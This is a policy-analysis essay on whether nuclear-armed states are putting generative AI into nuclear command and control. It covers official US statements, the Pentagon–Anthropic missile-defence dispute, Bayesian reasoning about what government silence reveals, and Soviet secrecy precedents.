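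### What Strategic Command has said

Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command before Correll, said in October 2024 that AI would "enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions. In March 2025 he told Congress that the command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that it needed data scientists to make full use of them. The command is probably at an early stage of adopting AI, since it was still asking for specialists.

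Correll has continued in the same direction. At the command's 2026 symposium, the admiral listed integrating AI and modernising NC3 among the Pentagon's current tasks, according to Salem in *STRATCOM*. Listing them together doesn't mean that the AI is going into NC3.

Like most official statements on the subject, these say "AI" or "AI/ML" without naming the kind of model.

In September 2025 Shanahan, an outside expert, said he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier about bringing AI into the "nuclear systems architecture", or with the narrow tools that Mishra and Reiner describe as already in use. Perhaps Shanahan meant only AI that shapes the decision itself. His statement still fits the public evidence on generative AI.

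Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is plausible because those uses can produce results sooner and a mistake in them usually does less harm. But intelligence and planning are also the most likely indirect routes into a nuclear decision, so AI could still influence nuclear commanders even if nuclear AI is a low priority.

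Saalman's survey of China, India and the United States is the broadest on the systems themselves, but it relies on open sources, and Saalman can often say only that a system "may" contain AI. For example, a US Air Force centre lists radio receivers and aircrew terminals for nuclear orders as places where AI could be used. The evidence for Russia, France and the United Kingdom is even weaker. Russia's classified armament programme reportedly provides for AI in its strategic nuclear forces, and the French agency that designs warheads can order Mistral's models, but neither fact shows that a language model has a nuclear role.

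### The missile-attack hypothetical

Nuclear attack also came up in the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael of the Pentagon asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei whether the company's ban on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them.

Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* and dated it to early December 2025. People familiar with the administration said Michael was outraged when Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence.

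A *Washington Post* report carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer* gave a slightly different version. A defence official said that the question concerned an intercontinental ballistic missile and that the meeting took place in January. In this account, Amodei said the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false". A spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract language Anthropic had proposed allowed missile defence. Amodei repeated the offer to Hegseth on 24 February.

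December is the more likely date, since Michael also said a meeting about exceptions took place that month. Both sides may be partly right, since Anthropic could have offered a written exception for missile defence while Amodei suggested a phone call for cases the contract did not cover. The drafts would show what the company offered in writing, but not what Amodei said at the meeting.

The question was about missile defence, and in neither account did the Pentagon ask to use Claude to launch a nuclear weapon. Missile defence tries to destroy a weapon already in flight. Modern American interceptors carry no nuclear warhead, so firing one at a false target wastes an expensive missile and may alarm another country. A nuclear launch in response to the same false alarm could kill millions of people and can't be undone. The case for automating interception is also stronger than the case for automating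 a nuclear launch, because the chance to hit an incoming warhead may last only seconds, whereas a state whose submarines can survive an attack can wait before it retaliates.

Steering an interceptor requires fast, exact calculation, so a language model would be a strange choice for the task. It could more plausibly help write the software or sort reports about the attack.

The two missions share information, though. American early-warning satellites can trigger missile defences as well as warn of a nuclear attack. Correll told senators that Strategic Command and Space Command were working together on the requirements for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, including its links to the system for threat warning and attack assessment. A model that the Pentagon approved for missile defence could therefore contribute to what the president hears about an attack.

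A senior defence official told the *Post* that the Pentagon still required a human in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons and was not considering a policy to hand that decision to AI. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, replied that the question was how much AI would influence that person.

### More time and fewer false alarms

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning argue that it could make war less likely. Agahi describes software that compares the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, and other software that detects faulty sensors and might have caught the failed chip of 1980. In 2022 a researcher at Dalian Maritime University in China argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgement.

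Most of these benefits would come from detectors, but a language model could also quickly search written records. In November 1979, it might have found the exercise schedule and shown that the attack on the screens matched the exercise. The officers worked this out themselves, but a faster answer would have been useful.

AI could give leaders more time to decide by speeding up the assessment of an attack. If a missile will land in 25 minutes and the staff need 10 to assess it, the leader has at most 15 left. Software that cuts the assessment to 4 minutes gives the leader 6 more. But the staff may need those 6 minutes to check the software's results, and commanders who get used to faster assessments may expect faster decisions. SIPRI worries that AI will shorten decision time in this way.

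A system that dismisses more doubtful signals to reduce false alarms is also more likely to dismiss a real attack. Engineers can't measure this risk well because no country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack. They have to rely on test launches and simulations, and an enemy would try to make its attack look different from both.

One compromise would be to use a language model only to look for reasons to doubt an alarm, such as an exercise, a repair or an announced test, and not to raise alarms itself. It could then give a leader a reason to wait, but not to strike. An adversary that knew this could announce a test on the day it planned to attack. This deception would do the least damage to a country whose submarines could still retaliate later, and the most to one that believed it had to launch before the missiles landed.

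## What official silence about nuclear uses does and does not show

As far as the public record shows, none of the five governments has said whether it uses or plans to use a generative model in its nuclear command system. This silence does not by itself show that a government has no such project or that it is hiding one, though some observers draw the first conclusion and others the second. Saltini noticed the gap in 2023 and wrote that it "doesn't automatically mean" either. Silence can still be evidence in some circumstances, which differ from country to country.

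### Silence, denials and assurances

Official silence means that a government has made no statement on the question. A denial is usually more informative than silence. A defence minister who told parliament that no generative model handled missile-warning data would risk a scandal if this were false, and that risk gives the denial some weight.

A refusal to comment shows at least that officials have heard the question. Saalman met a "concerted refusal" from Indian envoys to the UN to discuss how AI and nuclear issues are connected, though India isn't one of the five powers. Because the envoys all refused, they had probably been instructed to. But that instruction could be a standing rule against discussing nuclear weapons, so the refusals don't show whether India had a project to hide.

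General assurances are easy to mistake for answers about language models. All five governments have promised in some form that people will decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but this leaves open what software may do beforehand. Statements about "AI" that name no kind of model, such as US Strategic Command's 2025 testimony, also leave unclear whether they cover language models.

Counting how often governments mention AI and nuclear weapons together is a poor way to learn about AI in nuclear command. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, covers nuclear threats because officials feared that AI could help someone build a weapon. In China, much of the open discussion of AI and nuclear technology is about power stations. A keyword search would therefore find many documents from both countries that have nothing to do with nuclear command.

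### The premise behind each inference

A government's silence about nuclear uses of generative AI suggests that it has no such plans only if a government with plans would probably have mentioned them, and it suggests hidden plans only if a government without any would probably have said so. Either conclusion needs a reason, beyond the silence itself, to believe that the government would have spoken.

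In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet forces. Team B knew that the Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to find submarines without listening for them, and wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that the Americans had missed. It was also possible that the research hadn't worked yet.

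In February 1942, Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* uses his testimony as an example of faulty reasoning. Warren would surely have treated actual sabotage as ominous too, and no evidence can reduce a suspicion that grows whether or not the suspected thing happens.

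The correct calculation compares how likely silence is with a plan and without one. Let p be the chance of a plan before considering the silence, a the probability of silence if there is a plan, and b the probability of silence if there is none. The chance of a plan, given silence, is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a and b are equal, the answer is p, and the silence has taught the analyst nothing.

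Suppose an analyst initially estimates a 30 per cent chance that a state plans to integrate generative AI into its nuclear command. (The numbers in these examples are invented.) A secretive state might have a 95 per cent chance of staying silent if it has a plan and a 90 per cent chance if it has none. Out of 1,000 such states, 300 would have a plan and 285 of those would stay silent, while 630 of the 700 without a plan would also stay silent. Of the 915 silent states, 285 would have a plan, or about 31 per cent, so silence raises the analyst's estimate by about one percentage point.

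| Kind of state | Silent with a plan | Silent without a plan | Chance of a plan if silent | Chance of a plan if it speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretive | 0.95 | 0.90 | 31% | 18% |
| Open | 0.40 | 0.80 | 18% | 56% |
| Would gain by denying | 0.90 | 0.50 | 44% | 8% |

An open state with a plan would probably have announced it or revealed it by accident in a budget hearing, so its silence lowers the estimated probability of a plan to 18 per cent. But a state that would gain by denying a plan would often do so if it had none, so its silence raises the estimate to 44 per cent.

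The last column gives the estimate if the state makes any statement on the question. An open state would more often announce a use than deny one, while a state that gains by denying would usually deny. In each row, the average of the two estimates, weighted by the chances of silence and of a statement, must equal the starting figure of 30. An open state stays silent 68 per cent of the time, and 0.68 × 18 plus 0.32 × 56 comes to 30. Anyone who becomes more suspicious when a government is silent should therefore expect to become less suspicious when it speaks, and Warren's reasoning does not meet this requirement.

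Repeated silence may be no stronger evidence than a single silence. If an open state did not mention nuclear uses in three annual reports, an analyst who treated each report as independent evidence would cut the estimate from 30 per cent to 5. But one rule about classified subjects may have kept the matter out of all three. In that case the second and third reports add nothing, and the estimate should stay at the 18 per cent reached after the first.

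Nobody knows the true probabilities. An analyst can estimate them from how often a government disclosed similar programmes in the past, but that record omits programmes that are still secret, so it makes governments look more open than they are.

### What Soviet secrecy concealed

On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the Soviets were rehearsing a way to retaliate after an attack had killed their leaders. Blair, a former American missile-launch officer, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, now usually called Perimeter.

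In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio station part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and from then on the station could act without further orders. If its instruments detected nuclear explosions nearby and a loss of contact with the general staff, it would put together a launch order and transmit it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would take off and broadcast the order to the nuclear missiles below during a flight of about half an hour. Blair wrote that the station needed only a small team for mechanical tasks, though accounts differ on how much its officers could decide.

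The Soviets had devised Perimeter in the 1970s, and Blair's article appeared nine years after the rehearsal. The Independent reported that other specialists still thought the account unlikely but by no means impossible. James Woolsey, who was running the CIA when the article came out, said "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that" when a journalist later told him about the system, according to a post from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The commander of Russia's strategic missile forces publicly confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed.

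In 1985 the Soviet Union had a system for guaranteed nuclear retaliation, called Perimeter, but had not announced it. An analyst could reasonably have taken that silence as evidence that no such system existed, because guaranteed retaliation deters only an enemy who knows about it, a point made in the 1964 film *Dr Strangelove*. But two Russian sources quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* said that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, who would have less reason to launch early on a doubtful warning if they were sure that Moscow could hit back. Perimeter could do that without the Americans knowing about it.

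The Soviet laser site at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, illustrates the opposite mistake. In 1985 the Pentagon claimed in a booklet that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers able to attack satellites, but the long Soviet effort to build such a weapon had failed. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) draws on Kremlin documents to describe how the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov suggested in February 1987 that Americans be invited to see the site. Central Committee staff warned that visitors would quickly notice how old the equipment was, and the committee rejected the idea within a week.

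American scientists visited in July 1989. They found lasers of a kind that Western factories could easily buy, and a computer built from transistor boards wired together. "It was sort of a relic," said Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist. The Soviet government could have proved the Pentagon wrong two years earlier, but it was too embarrassed to show the site. Anyone who assumed that a country without the weapon would gladly allow a visit would have taken the refusal as confirmation that the weapon existed.

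A government may also be hiding something other than what its rivals suspect. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) recounts how Major General George Keegan, a former head of US Air Force intelligence, claimed publicly in 1977 that the Soviets were developing a particle-beam weapon near Semipalatinsk. The evidence included a concrete building 700 feet long, parts of enormous steel spheres and tank cars full of liquid hydrogen. President Carter and the CIA rejected the claim, but it still helped to expand American research on beam weapons.

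A tour in September 1992 showed that the Soviets had been testing nuclear rocket engines there. The spheres were fuel tanks. Moscow had never announced the programme, and it scheduled tests for times when American satellites weren't overhead. Keegan had correctly suspected that the site was hiding something but misidentified what it was. Outsiders could make the same mistake about AI. A government that says nothing about an upgrade to its warning system might be hiding a better detector that uses no language model.

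Denials can be false, too. The Soviet Union insisted for years that its radar at Krasnoyarsk was legal. A Kremlin official acknowledged in an internal memo in December 1986 that the radar violated the 1972 treaty on missile defence, but the foreign minister didn't admit this in public until 1989.

These cases show that both premises can be false, even when they seem like common sense. But they can't establish how often official silence conceals a programme. They all come from one unusually secretive government, and historians know about them only because the secrets became public.

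### Reasons for saying nothing

The most obvious reason for silence is ordinary secrecy. Governments classify how their nuclear command works because an enemy who knew the details could attack it. This secrecy applies whether or not a system contains a language model, so silence from a secretive state is weak evidence either way.

A government may also want its rivals to be unsure. If an adversary suspects that AI has made a warning system faster, it may be less willing to launch a surprise attack. A state without any such AI can get this benefit by keeping quiet, so it has a reason not to issue a truthful denial.

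A government may also be undecided. The calculation above allows only for a plan or no plan, and a ministry that has ordered a study and postponed the choice doesn't fit well under either. This was probably common in 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. If a government is undecided, its silence doesn't hide a decision or indicate what it will choose next year.

Some officials don't distinguish between kinds of AI. Participants in Saltini's workshops reported general confusion among policy specialists about what AI is and how its various types might affect nuclear command. An official who calls everything "AI" could describe a project that uses a language model without saying so, and wouldn't think to rule language models out.

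### How much each government normally publishes

The United States is the closest of the five to the open state in the table. Saalman found that it publishes far more about AI and nuclear forces than China does, and a US Air Force doctrine document from August 2025 lists the kinds of equipment in the service's part of NC3, such as terminals and radios. But a government can disclose its equipment and not its software, and Congress can hear about sensitive projects in closed session. If the chance that a state with a plan stays silent were 0.60 instead of 0.40, the estimated chance of a plan would fall only to 24 per cent. American silence about generative models in nuclear command is therefore only weak evidence against a settled plan.

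Official silence about a policy does not necessarily mean that the policy has been dropped. When the Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, Saalman sensibly left open whether the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop still applied. The administration repeated the promise the following May.

Britain's defence ministry is fairly open about some of its planning, but Saltini found almost nothing on how AI relates to its nuclear strategy beyond the promise of human control. In 2021 Britain stopped publishing how many of its warheads are ready for use. A ministry that withholds that number is unlikely to describe its nuclear software, so its silence should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it uses AI in its nuclear forces.

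Saltini gives two reasons for French officials' silence. In 2023 they thought AI was too immature to treat seriously in nuclear doctrine, and French debate is traditionally so conservative that even raising AI can look like a departure from settled policy. The first reason has weakened, since the defence ministry now gives all its staff a generative assistant. The second would keep officials quiet whether or not they planned to use AI in nuclear forces, so their silence is also almost worthless as evidence of such plans.

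China has published little about how its nuclear command works. Its November 2025 white paper lists early warning and command and control among the capabilities it wants for its nuclear force, but gives few details. China is also the state most likely to gain from denying that it uses language models in nuclear command. It promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and a denial would suit that policy and put pressure on Washington. Its silence might therefore be slightly suspicious. But a denial would also invite demands for proof, which China does not want to encourage, and Sary Shagan shows that a government with nothing to hide may not say so. It would be reasonable to raise the estimated probability of such use by a few points, but not to 44 per cent.

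Russia discloses the least about nuclear uses of AI. Saltini tabulated what officials and experts in each country had written about AI for five functions relevant to nuclear command, from early warning to secure communications. The Russian entries all rely on experts alone, while the American entries cite official sources for all five functions. Russian leaders do talk about nuclear weapons to frighten people, as Putin did when he presented several new ones in a 2018 speech, but a model that summarises warning reports wouldn't serve that purpose. Given its history with Perimeter as well, Russia fits the description of the secretive state almost exactly.

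### What has changed since 2023

Governments and researchers discuss AI and nuclear weapons together far more than they used to. The only nuclear subject in China's 2017 national AI plan was security at nuclear power stations, and the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy left out nuclear forces. In March 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration published a strategy for AI in nuclear deterrence, which covers designing, simulating, manufacturing and maintaining weapons. A year later Strategic Command told Congress about bringing AI into the nuclear systems architecture.

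The Pentagon's silence in 2018 may have reflected its position at the time, but it was a poor guide to its position in 2025. Even where silence is evidence that a government has no plan, it is evidence only for that moment, and generative AI models have improved a great deal since 2023.

Nuclear uses of AI are now routinely discussed outside government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, describes integration as already under way and the safeguards as missing. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has a project on how advanced AI will enter NC3. Its staff discussed their early findings with practitioners at Strategic Command's symposium in the summer (Cortino, 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*). The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command*, published in November 2026,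 covers how to make human control work in practice. Agahi wrote the same month that modernising American NC3 was making the question of how to integrate AI more pressing.

Saltini's observation that the debate leaves out nuclear weapons is therefore out of date. The governments discuss AI in nuclear forces, or human control, but they still do not discuss whether a generative model has a place in the command system. Outside experts also often write just "AI", without specifying whether they mean generative models.

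### Evidence that would settle more

Inspection would be the most informative because it doesn't depend on a government's word. American visitors to the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1987 took more than 1,000 photographs without interference. But software is harder to inspect than a radar, and no nuclear power would let foreigners search its command system. A country's own auditors are a more realistic choice because they have the clearances, and American auditors have already reported once on nuclear command equipment that used floppy disks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out new fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. A public summary naming the kinds of model the reviewers found, and where, would be better evidence than anything available now.

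A specific contract term is the next best evidence. If a government required a supplier to deliver a language model for attack assessment, both sides would have signed a description of that use. A clause barring the model from nuclear command would be informative in the same way. The term "any lawful use" is too broad to count, because it permits a nuclear role without showing that anyone wants one.

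A certification standard would set out the tests a generative model had to pass before it could enter a nuclear system. Engineers seldom write detailed standards for equipment that nobody intends to use, so a standard would be good evidence of planning, though some governments might prepare one just in case. However, a standard that required the same output every time from the same input would be almost a ban, because most language models as normally run would fail it. Saalman lists nuclear certification among the areas where the United States may be using AI, but that seems to mean AI that helps to certify nuclear equipment, not a standard for the AI itself.

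A budget line is weaker evidence. It would show that somebody had asked for money, but legislators can refuse the request, and the title might be as vague as "decision support". A line that named the kind of model and continued for several years would be much more useful, since governments don't usually keep paying to maintain software they never installed.

Contracts, standards and budget lines can reveal a plan to use generative AI in nuclear operations, but their absence from the public record doesn't rule one out, because the government may have classified them. Apart from inspection, the only direct evidence that no plan exists is an official statement ruling out specific uses. A government could say, for example, that no generative model summarises warning data, assesses attacks or drafts nuclear options, and that it isn't developing one to do so.

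An exclusion ranks last for reliability because a government can lie, but it is far easier to obtain than an inspection and much more informative than a general assurance. Suppose the estimated chance that a state has a plan is 30 per cent. If 90 per cent of states with a plan and 95 per cent of those without one would promise human control, hearing that promise would lower the estimate to 29 per cent. If only 10 per cent of states with a plan would risk a false exclusion, and 40 per cent of those without one would issue a true one, hearing an exclusion would lower the estimate to about 10 per cent.
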